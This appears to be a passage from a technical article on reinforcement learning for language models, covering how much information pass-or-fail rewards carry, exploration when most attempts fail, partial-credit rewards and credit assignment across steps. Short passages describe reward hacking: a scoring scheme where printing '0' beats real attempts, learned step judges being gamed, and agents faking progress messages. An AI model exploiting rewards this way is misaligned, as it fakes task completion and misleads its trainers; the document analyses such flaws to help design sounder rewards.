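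A second experiment planted secrets in the training data, such as the code "49" for a made-up user. The model could not work these out from the prompt, so it had to memorize them to answer correctly. With supervised fine-tuning, it stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% in the eight-digit ones. With GRPO, it stored none in either case.

With eight-digit secrets, GRPO never sampled a correct answer, so it had none to reward. For each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the data, it sampled 1,536 answers over the whole run, and up to ten were right. Each correct answer contained the whole secret, and GRPO rewarded it by making those digits more likely. Before training, the average secret had a probability of about 1 in 550. At that rate, 1,536 scores can carry roughly 30 bits, over four times the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code. Even so, the model's surprisal on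 these secrets fell only from 9.1 bits to 8.9, still worse than a uniform guess among two-digit numbers. GRPO was limited here by how little it learned from each rare success, which the entropy bound alone would not have predicted.

On the additions, the model was usually right already, so GRPO repeatedly rewarded the same answers, and the model did store some of them. The difference between the methods is therefore largest for facts the model would almost never produce by chance. Tan and colleagues tested one model with half a billion parameters on two synthetic tasks. They used standard settings, so a longer run or a higher learning rate might narrow the gap.

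The storage measurements by Tan and colleagues also affect one of Ord's calculations. Ord checked his figure of 3 bits per pretraining token by dividing the size of GPT-4's weights, at about 30 bits per parameter, by its number of training tokens. But a model can't reliably store 30 bits in each parameter. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model to memorise random text, it stored just under 4 bits per parameter. If GPT-4 is similar, it can store about 0.4 bits per training token, which is still 4,000 times the most that a pass-or-fail score can provide per token in a 10,000-token attempt.

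### Selecting abilities or adding them

These results bear on a dispute among researchers about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities to a language model or mainly makes it choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. If it only improves reliability, progress from training on scores alone should slow once the model does reliably what it used to do occasionally, and any further improvement would have to come from pretraining or a teacher.

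The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem with pass rate p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If training raises p from 1% to 10%, pass@1 rises tenfold, but pass@256 only rises from 92% to nearly 100%. A model that has only become more reliable should therefore improve at small k and change little at large k. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, and at large k the base models even did better than the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

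Akgül and colleagues compared the base model's most likely next token with that of its trained counterpart, given the same preceding text, in four pairs of models. The two tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's top five.

They also let the base model write solutions but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy necessarily matched the trained model's exactly, because both models always took their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's own text. The important finding is that the models disagreed on only a small number of tokens.

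They then tried to get the same gains cheaply with a method called ReasonMaxxer. It samples 20 solutions to each of 150 problems, keeps 50 problems that have both correct and incorrect solutions, and trains a small adapter on the tokens where the base model was uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score on six benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2% for about $5. Of two publicly available models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, one reached 41.0% at an estimated cost of $600 and the other reached 48.5% at an estimated $6,300.

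ReasonMaxxer, which Akgül and colleagues call "RL-free", still rewards successes and penalises failures, much like one large GRPO update on a fixed batch. The amount of information it uses matters more to the dispute than whether it is called RL. The 3,000 sampled solutions provide at most 3,000 bits about correctness, apart from a small validation set used to choose settings. An adjustment found with so few bits is unlikely to contain much new mathematics.

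However, changing a small number of tokens can still substantially change what the model can do. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a less circular version of the swapping experiment on 120 AIME problems. In a single attempt, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of them and the trained version solved 19.3%. The researchers then used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. This combination solved 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

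A typical response in that experiment has about 6,200 tokens, of which about 250 came from the trained model. If the base model would have made each of those choices 30% of the time, it would make all 250 with a probability of about 1 in 10¹³⁰. The base model does succeed sometimes, because many other sequences also lead to the right answer. But showing that every token was among the top five is much weaker than showing that the base model could have written the response.

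Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest account of selection, in which training only makes the model favour what it already considers likely. A sampling method that sharpens the base model's preferences gave no consistent gain on AIME over always taking the most likely token. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain from training. Using the base model's top choice at the points where the two models disagreed added little. The base model's preferences did not show which option to take at those points, so the trained model had evidently learned this in training.

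However, the trained model had lost some of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 61.4% of the problems, while the combination of the two models solved 67.5%.

Mao and colleagues provide stranger evidence that the starting model matters. They trained models with random rewards, which can each have a full bit of entropy but carry no information about correctness, and some models still improved. One experiment compared two versions of OLMo-2, from just before and just after the start of a later training stage with more task-focused data. When both trained on the same attempts by the later version, with the same random rewards, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 percentage points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The best runs did far better, with one going from 13.5% to 80%, but the averages are fairer evidence because picking the best run by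 its accuracy brings back information about correctness.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. A higher score after training therefore does not prove that the model learned from the rewards. Correct rewards can still matter a great deal. With them, two OLMo-2 versions that both started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, so the starting accuracy did not show how much each could gain.

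Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) discuss new capabilities in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny adapter to imitate the resulting model and rounded the adapter's parameters to five possible values. Bridgewater (2026), the investment firm whose AI lab took part, puts the size of such an update at a few kilobytes. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the uncompressed models' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

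An update this small can memorise little of hundreds of thousands of training problems, and Zhu and colleagues use this limit to guarantee a minimum accuracy on new problems from the same source. With 95% probability, that accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus a penalty that grows roughly with √(C/m), where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. For their 456,285 mathematics problems, the penalty would be about 7 percentage points for an update of 5,000 bits, but an update of 5 million bits would make it too large for the guarantee to be useful. The guaranteed accuracies were 9% to 51% above the base model's.

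This is good evidence that the gains carry over to new problems of the same kind. But it concerns single-attempt accuracy, which would also rise if the model had only become more reliable. Training the tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning gave guarantees about 15% lower, so an update small enough to store can still be hard to find from scores alone.

The best evidence that training can expand what a model can solve comes from adding information. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning left their average pass@256 0.5 percentage points below the base models'. In another version, the researchers found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then applied reinforcement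 learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. This raised average pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models'.

That gain did not come from the scores alone. At one bit per token, a single 1,000-token solution from a teacher carries as much information as 1,000 scores at their most informative. Pass@256 is also an imperfect test of what a model can do, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Still, the comparison fits the results on planted secrets. Scores strengthened what the models already produced, but anything the models did not produce had to come from another source.

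AlphaZero is the main reason not to conclude that reinforcement learning can only select from what a model learned in pretraining. It started from random play, so it had no pretrained skills to select from. Each round of training changed which positions it reached and which moves it considered, and the next round built on that. Language models might improve in the same way over a long enough run, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training did expand what a model could solve. The small mathematics models in most of these studies trained too briefly to rule this out. But each round needs some successes to build on. AlphaZero could count on them because it played against itself, so one side won every decisive game, whereas a language model may fail every attempt at a hard problem.

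## When almost every attempt fails

A model that learns from its own successes has to produce some first. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the exploration problem. A policy receives scores only for the actions it tries, and it mostly tries actions to which it already assigns high probability.

Suppose the model writes eight programs to compute a median and all of them fail. Every reward and the group's mean are 0, so each attempt has an advantage of 0 and the rewards produce no update. The failed programs still take as much compute to generate as any others. A group in which all eight pass also produces no update, but then the model has little left to learn.

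If attempts are independent, all N attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^N and all of them pass with probability p^N. In round figures:

| Pass rate p | All of 8 fail | All of 8 pass | All of 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 43% | 0% |

At a pass rate of 50%, eight attempts all get the same score less than 1% of the time. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens in more than nine groups in ten, and those groups are wasted. An average pass rate can hide how many groups are wasted. *I-SDPO* (2026) sets out the right calculation, which finds the probability of a wasted group for each problem and then averages those probabilities. If half the problems in a set have a pass rate of 20% and the other half 0%, the average pass rate is 10%, but 58% of groups of eight fail completely,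 not the 43% expected if every problem had a 10% pass rate.

Hopeless problems are common in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 32 attempts at each of the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems in a standard training set. The model failed all 32 attempts on more than half of them.

They then collected problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and tried the usual ways of encouraging exploration. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable output, made the model's choice of tokens increasingly random, but it solved no more problems than with ordinary training. Loosening GRPO's limit on how much the probability of a rare successful token can rise had much the same effect. Rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts did worse than the ordinary reward, since the model still has to succeed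 at least once to earn it. Random variation in single tokens is probably a poor way to find a solution that needs a different plan.

### No signal and noisy signal

A group with one success still produces an update, but a noisy one. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) gives the advantage of each success as √((N − k)/k) when k of N attempts succeed. In a group of eight, that is 1 with four successes and 2.65 with one. A single success can't be averaged with others, so even a pointless comment in the one correct program gets the full 2.65.

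At a pass rate of 1%, about one in thirteen groups of eight attempts contains a success, and nearly always just one. The model therefore learns nothing from about a dozen groups, then gets a large update whose direction is set by a single program.

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in such an update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. At a pass rate of p, that variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the bound is 25 times higher at 1%, all else equal. Without the division, the lone success has an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65, so the push is smaller but still depends on one program.

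A better baseline can reduce the noise. The method in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps a running estimate of the pass rate for each problem instead of recalculating it from each small group. If that estimate is 1%, a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.01, so even eight failures out of eight change the model slightly. But the change only makes those eight programs less likely and doesn't indicate which of the countless alternatives would work.

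### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

Training can lose a rare method even when half of a model's attempts succeed. Suppose the model writes programs to find the median of a list. Half are correct, and nearly all of those sort the list, but one program in a hundred uses a faster method that avoids a full sort. A group of eight attempts will usually contain both successes and failures, so it produces an update, but it will seldom contain the faster method.

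Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. If τ is the probability of the rare correct solution, a group of N produces an update and misses that solution with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (p − τ)^N − (1 − p)^N

The first term is the chance that no attempt uses the rare solution. The other two subtract the cases in which those attempts are all correct or all wrong, since such groups produce no update. For p = 50% and τ = 1%, the result is 49% with two attempts, 92% with eight, 72% with 32 and 28% with 128. The risk is greatest for intermediate group sizes because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

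Such an update makes the successful sorting programs more likely and other programs less likely, which can include correct ones that the group missed. The pass rate then rises while the faster method disappears. In a simulated policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions.

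Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and averaged its results over six benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

With groups of eight attempts, a common choice, the trained model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the untrained one. F-GRPO reduces this decline by shrinking updates on problems that the model already solves often. It multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share of successes)^γ, where γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven successes in eight keeps 35% of its weight, and a group with one success keeps 94%. F-GRPO with groups of eight roughly matched ordinary GRPO with groups of 32, using a quarter of the attempts.

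Part of F-GRPO's benefit came from changing the model less. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates, pass@256 in mathematics recovered to 69.2%. On tests outside mathematics, F-GRPO kept a clearer lead, at 63.3% against 57.9%. In their maze experiments, pass@k fell during training even though each maze had only one route that counted as correct, so some of the loss must come from progress on one problem hurting another. F-GRPO also doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because it multiplies advantages that are already zero.

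### Training first on similar material

The most direct remedy is to show the model some solutions before reinforcement learning starts. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Anqi Qu measured how few are needed, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem combined two to four operations.

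Three small models learned to perform each of two operations almost perfectly, but never saw the two combined. On 150 test problems that combined them, none produced a correct answer in 64 attempts. Two were still at zero after 150 GRPO updates, while the third, a Gemma model, rose to 48%. According to the training records, the Gemma model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO began, and those few successes provided enough reward for it to start improving.

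A hundred worked examples of combined operations brought one of the stuck models, Qwen3-1.7B, to 6% before reinforcement learning and 45% after it. With 300 examples, it started at 75% and reached 99%. Being able to do every step of a solution was therefore not enough if the model never combined the steps. These numbers are unlikely to hold for real tasks, which don't divide so neatly into known operations.

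This kind of preparation also uses compute that could go to reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between the two, using models with 100 million parameters and artificial arithmetic problems. Splitting the budget beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of it on preparation gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems slightly beyond the original training, while the hardest problems benefited from spending 80% on reinforcement learning.

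Training on the wrong examples can make a model worse. When Qu, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned their model on complete human solutions to its hard problems, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48% to 34%. They attribute this to the difference between how people write up solutions and how the model reasons. Cai and colleagues had better results with 20 solutions a round from a teacher model instructed to reflect on its work and explore several approaches. The style of the solutions may therefore matter as much as their correctness, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

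### Ordering tasks by difficulty

A curriculum starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves to harder ones as it improves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained their models on problems with up to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, which the models had almost never solved. On problems with ten or fewer operations, reinforcement learning improved only single-attempt accuracy.

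Ordering problems this way requires measuring how hard each one is for the current model, which takes many attempts. Cai and colleagues allowed up to 256 attempts per problem with each of three random seeds, and repeated the measurement before every round. A problem the model never solves therefore takes 768 attempts to classify, enough for 96 GRPO groups of eight. Their results also don't separate the effect of the ordering from that of the teacher's solutions.

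Adding easier problems can slow progress on the hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues trained their model on 256 hard problems and reached 13.6% single-attempt accuracy on them. When they added 256 easier problems, accuracy on the hard ones was 8.2%, and when they added about 1,000, it was 2.2%. They call this ray interference, in which training favours problems that already yield rewards and the resulting changes get in the way of learning the others. A trainer could easily miss it, since accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 50% to 62% as the easier problems were added.

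Their alternative was to make the hard problems themselves easier. POPE gives the model the opening of a human solution and asks it to finish the rest. It uses the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. Half of the training problems come with this help. When tested without help, accuracy on the hard problems was 15.5%, and it was still 14.0% when the training mixture included the 1,000 easier problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that the success rate rises almost steadily with the length of the opening, so a trainer can adjust the difficulty by changing the length.

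Qu, Setlur and colleagues suggest that practice with help improves performance without it because the model often goes back over the steps it was given, and so practises reasoning that it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to those steps. It then did better on problems with help and worse on those without, as they would expect if their explanation were right. The method needs a written solution for every hard problem, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

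### Equal opponents and larger groups

Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, as it did for AlphaZero, because the opponent improves along with the model. If there are no draws, eight games between equals almost always include both wins and losses.

The main limitation is that the task has to be a contest with rules that determine a winner. A mathematics problem doesn't get easier because the model is weak. A trainer could turn programming into a contest by rewarding one model for writing median programs and another for finding lists that break them, but would still need a reliable way to compute the right median for every new list. A 50% win rate also shows only that the two sides are well matched, and both could be poor.

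Making more attempts works for any task with a pass rate above zero, but the number needed grows quickly as the pass rate falls. At a pass rate of p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, or 300 at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. At 12,000 tokens per attempt, the 300 attempts use 3.6 million tokens on a single problem and produce three successes on average.

A common compromise is to replace uninformative groups. According to the survey of such methods in *EP-GRPO* (2026), DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects groups whose attempts all have the same score and samples again, so that every update uses groups with mixed results. But the discarded attempts still use compute, and the hardest problems are the most likely to drop out.

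### Partial credit

A trainer can also change the reward so that failed attempts don't all score the same. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026). In one task, the model had to produce a particular line from a film. It received the sparse reward only if it produced the whole line. The dense reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target, so a near miss scored almost as much as a perfect copy.

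The second task was one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation describes two lines, which contain 51 and 67 such points. Both lines pass through (0, 0), which is counted only once, so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, a second language model checked each finished attempt for five steps towards this answer. Together the steps were worth 0.6, and the right answer was worth 1.

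| Task and model | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, same model trained to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the original model, but the table supports a narrower claim. Partial credit helped a great deal when the model succeeded occasionally, but whenever the measured success rate started at 0.00%, it also ended there. In the last row, the model's average reward rose to about 0.6. The scheme gave that reward for completing all five steps without the right answer, or for answering 118, so the model may have learned most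 of the solution but not how to finish it.

The AIME reward was also designed by hand for a single problem whose solution was already known. Partial credit is easier to design for programming, where it can be the share of tests passed, but it seems to help less. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared this partial credit with the all-or-nothing reward using RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy was 40.8% with partial credit and 41.0% without. With GRPO, partial credit sped up early training but gave no lasting advantage.

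Partial credit also creates new ways to score well without doing the task. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) scores a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything, with the rest depending on tests. A one-line program that prints "0" always earns at least 0.6, while a serious attempt that passes every test 10% of the time and crashes otherwise averages only 0.28. The reward therefore favours printing "0" over attempting the task, although it is meant to guide the policy towards a working program.

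Designers can remove some of these incentives if they foresee them. Clay and colleagues made later steps worth more than early ones to discourage stopping partway, and deducted 0.3 for going in circles and 0.5 for leaving out a final answer in the required format. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives an agent credit when its program prints progress messages, such as confirmation that the data has loaded. A separate copy of the model inserts the commands that print these messages, because an agent that wrote its own could collect the credit without loading anything.

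## Working out which steps earned the score

Partial credit depends on a designer who knows a task's milestones in advance. Credit assignment is the more general problem of working out which steps of an attempt caused its result.

A step's credit is the difference between two expected results from the same state:

credit = E[R if the model takes this step] − E[R if it takes a stated alternative]

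R is the final reward, and E averages over the ways the rest of the attempt could go. Suppose the model has written the first line of a program that finds a median. If the next line sorts the list, the finished program passes 40% of the time, and if not, 2% of the time. The sorting line's credit is 0.38 compared with not sorting. If the policy sorts half the time, its average pass rate is 21%, so the line's credit compared with that average is 0.19, which is the step's advantage. Both credits also depend on the policy that finishes the program, because a policy that can find a median without sorting loses less by leaving the sort out.

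A line's credit is how much it changes the program's chance of passing. This differs from how plausible the line is and from how likely the program is to pass. An accurate comment is plausible, but it gets no credit if the program would pass just as often without it. If a program has a 90% chance of passing both before and after a line, that line contributed nothing. A line that raises the chance from 1% to 10% contributed something, even though the program will probably still fail.

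### One choice in a thousand

An example shows how much information about credit the policy gradient wastes. Suppose an attempt consists of 1,000 fair coin flips, and only one decides the reward, which is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The learner knows this rule but doesn't know which flip matters.

The learner can find the flip that determines the reward by elimination. After a reward of +1, it rules out every flip that came up tails, and after −1 it rules out every flip that came up heads. Each attempt removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so after ten attempts only about one of the original 999 is left. This is close to the best possible, since each reward provides 1 bit and identifying one flip in 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

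The policy gradient instead pushes every flip towards the side it landed on after a +1 and away from it after a −1. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, the push on each flip is proportional to its value times the reward. This product is always 1 for the flip that matters. For each of the others it is +1 or −1 at random, so its average over n attempts is typically about 1/√n away from zero. The combined size of these 999 errors is about √(999/n), which is larger than the true signal until n reaches about 1,000.

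The example is artificial in several ways. Elimination works only because the learner knows that exactly one flip matters and that the reward is never wrong. A single mistake by the checker would make the learner discard the right answer. The comparison also understates how well the policy gradient does, because the flip that matters stands out from most individual flips long before its signal exceeds their combined noise. The noise is also harmless here because the other 999 flips don't affect the reward, so a learner that copied one successful attempt in full would earn +1 every time. In a language model, all the choices share the same weights, so a random update to one can damage another, and a copied attempt is no use on the next problem.

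The flips are also independent, which keeps the noise down. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, points out that the variance of a sum of T terms includes a covariance for every pair of terms, and 1,000 tokens form 499,500 pairs. If the tokens' contributions tend to point the same way, the variance can grow with the square of the length instead of in proportion to it. Jang also notes an easy improvement for tasks that give rewards along the way. The update for each step should count only later rewards, because the step can't have affected earlier ones. This makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end.

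### When a comparison measures credit

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and sets out when credit can be measured. Under one sufficient condition, an experimenter restores the exact state before a step, runs the step and the alternative from there, and then uses the same policy, time limit and checker for both. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the step's credit.

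The other result shows that a text log may not reveal even whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between servers A and B. It can see a warning light on the screen, but the log records only text. It picks B when the light is green and A otherwise, and it always succeeds. This record fits two opposite situations:

| | Server A works | Server B works | Credit of A compared with B |
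|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | Always | Only when the light is green | +0.5 |
| Situation 2 | Only when the light is not green | Always | −0.5 |

If the light is green half the time, the logs look the same in both situations, so analyzing them can't distinguish the two. More logs of the same kind wouldn't help.

This problem arises only if something missing from the log influenced the agent's choice. If the agent had seen only the logged text and picked a server at random, comparing attempts with the same text would be fair. Logs are therefore more reliable for a model that writes a single answer than for an agent that sees images, talks to people or works alongside other agents.

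Most practical methods don't restore states, so they estimate credit or use a stand-in for it. Zhang accepts that these signals can improve training but argues that researchers shouldn't call them causal without checking them against real reruns.

### Value functions

A value function, such as PPO's critic, estimates the chance of success at each point in an attempt. A step's credit is the change in that estimate. Suppose a program is meant to find the median of a list, and the critic estimates a 30% chance of success after the first line, 70% after the line that sorts the list, and 5% after a line that returns the wrong element. The sorting line gets a credit of +0.40 and the faulty line gets −0.65. When the program fails, the estimate falls from 5% to zero. The three changes add up to −0.30, which is the final reward of 0 minus the first estimate of 0.30.

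The critic learns from the results of past attempts. It can also learn from its own later estimates, by moving its estimate at each step towards the next step's estimate. This method, called temporal difference learning, is less noisy because each target depends on one step instead of the rest of the attempt. But a wrong estimate late in the attempt spreads to earlier steps. PPO usually blends the two.

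Apart from needing a second network, the main drawback is bias. If the critic has learned that long programs usually fail, it may penalise a useful line for making the program longer. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tries to limit the effect of this bias by estimating how reliable the critic's predictions are and giving less weight to the unreliable ones. It reports gains of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate across five agent benchmarks and three models.

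### Fresh continuations

A trainer can also measure the chance of success directly. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2025) has the policy finish a solution several times from each of several intermediate points. The share of attempts that succeed estimates the value of that point, and a step's credit is the change in value from before the step to after it. Zhang reports that this beat PPO's learned critic on two sets of mathematics problems.

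Estimating the chance of success at each point in a solution takes many continuations. Running ten from each of 20 points adds 200 partial attempts per solution, and the estimates are still rough. When the chance of success is near 50%, an estimate from ten continuations has a standard error of 16 percentage points. If a step changes the chance by 5 percentage points, it takes about 200 continuations from before the step and 200 from after it to bring the standard error of the difference down to 5 percentage points, which is as large as the change itself.

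These estimates avoid bias from a critic, but they measure how well the current policy would finish, which can change as it trains. A smaller technical problem is that feeding the same text back into a model doesn't always reproduce its exact internal state, so Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to see how much the results vary on their own.

GiGPO, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues, makes similar comparisons without extra attempts. It finds states that several attempts at a task passed through, such as standing in front of the same closed fridge, and compares what happened after each action taken there. It can't make these comparisons when states don't recur, and it provides no training signal about the task when every attempt fails.

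### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt. Early versions learned from steps that people had labelled as right or wrong. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, produced the labels automatically by sampling continuations from each step and marking the step as correct if enough of them reached the right answer. Once trained, the model can score a step without sampling continuations. But it also learns from mistakes in the labels, such as a faulty step marked as correct because the continuations repaired it.

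DeepSeek-AI tried process rewards while developing DeepSeek-R1 but abandoned them. They reported that general reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps, and that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people can't label steps on the scale required. They also found that using a learned model to judge steps leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the model takes more compute and complicates training. They still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the added compute and complexity.

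Since then, researchers have made the most progress on the first two problems. An agent's attempt divides naturally into turns, each consisting of an action and the environment's response. A general-purpose model can now judge those turns without step labels.

In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each attempt, they gave it the full log, including the outcome, and asked whether each step had made progress. They subtracted the average probability for the task from each step's probability, divided the difference by the spread, and added the result to GRPO's advantage. They trained the policy, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 150 rounds of 128 attempts.

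On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet, the success rate rose from 66.3% with GRPO to 90.0%. In rooms the agent had not seen in training, it rose from 63.7% to 92.9%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run and took under 2% of the training time. The runs also used over a third fewer environment steps than GRPO's because the agents finished sooner.

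The gain was probably large because GRPO had so little to learn from at the start. In the first round, every attempt failed in 9 of the 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of the 16 WebShop groups. The step scores still separated actions such as opening the fridge from actions that did nothing.

However, the scores measure apparent progress, and rewarding apparent progress can teach the wrong habit. On WebShop, the untrained agent often chose the wrong options and bought the wrong products, so those steps scored badly, while searching and going back scored well. Training on these scores would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less, although it can succeed only by buying something. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training, so they compared each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. The final reward then determined how often the agent should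 buy.

Potential-based shaping is a safer way to add progress scores to a reward. It adds the change in progress at each step, so moving forward and then back earns nothing overall. Under standard assumptions, this leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding the level of progress instead can make it worthwhile for the agent to linger near the end of a task. Fan and colleagues don't use potential-based shaping, and they acknowledge that their scores can change what the policy finally learns.

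### Dense rewards from LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more detailed way for a general-purpose model to score attempts. The verifier averages the levels of a 20-level scale, weighting each by the probability the model gives it, whereas an ordinary judge might choose the most likely rating from 1 to 5. It can also average over repeated evaluations and several criteria.

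In one example, the verifier compared two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which was correct. An ordinary judge rated them 100 times and scored the correct one higher 12 times. The other 88 ratings were ties, which give no usable comparison. The verifier never tied, but it scored the correct attempt higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times.

Kwok and colleagues then used the verifier's scores as rewards in two experiments:

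| | Robot task | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | π0, a robot-control model | Qwen3-8B |
| Method without the verifier | An off-policy method that reuses stored attempts | GRPO |
| What the verifier scores | Progress in ten frames of each video | Each complete solution |
| Runs per condition | 5 | 3 |
| Sample efficiency, in training steps | 1.8 times | About 1.1 times |

The robot experiment used one simulated task, which involved ketchup. With the dense reward, the robot reached the same success rate in fewer environment steps, and its final success rate was 0.76, compared with 0.69 without it. By default, the researchers added progress scores only to successful attempts, so the gain came from more detailed feedback on successes, not from learning more from failures.

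The mathematics experiment didn't assign credit to individual steps. The verifier gave each solution one score, which helps when all 16 solutions in a group are wrong, but GRPO still applied the resulting advantage to every token. The experiment also limited solutions to 512 tokens, which left little room for long reasoning.

Neither figure includes the verifier's compute. In mathematics, the verifier ranked each group of solutions by comparing pairs, and the first round alone takes 16 comparisons per group, or 1,024 per training step. Saving about a tenth of the training steps may not make up for the extra compute. The tradeoff would be much more favorable on a physical robot.

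### Hindsight and counterfactuals

Hindsight methods examine a finished attempt, usually with knowledge of its result. Some use a language model to predict what would have happened if a particular step had been different. This avoids rerunning the environment, but the answer is only as reliable as the model's prediction. Knowing that an attempt succeeded can also make a lucky step look like a good decision.

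Other methods remove a step and measure how the estimated chance of success changes. This can mislead when steps depend on each other. If a program sorts its list twice, removing either line makes no difference, so both appear useless. Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by averaging a step's contribution over combinations of the others. Ten steps have 1,024 combinations, so in practice researchers sample some of them.

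*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the guesswork by using the checker's individual tests. A checker for a flight-booking task might test whether the agent completed the booking, stayed within budget and chose the right route. If the attempt failed, VICT identifies which test results would have to change for it to pass. It then searches the log for the action that determined each of those results and gives that action more of the blame. If it can't establish a clear link, it leaves GRPO's advantage unchanged.

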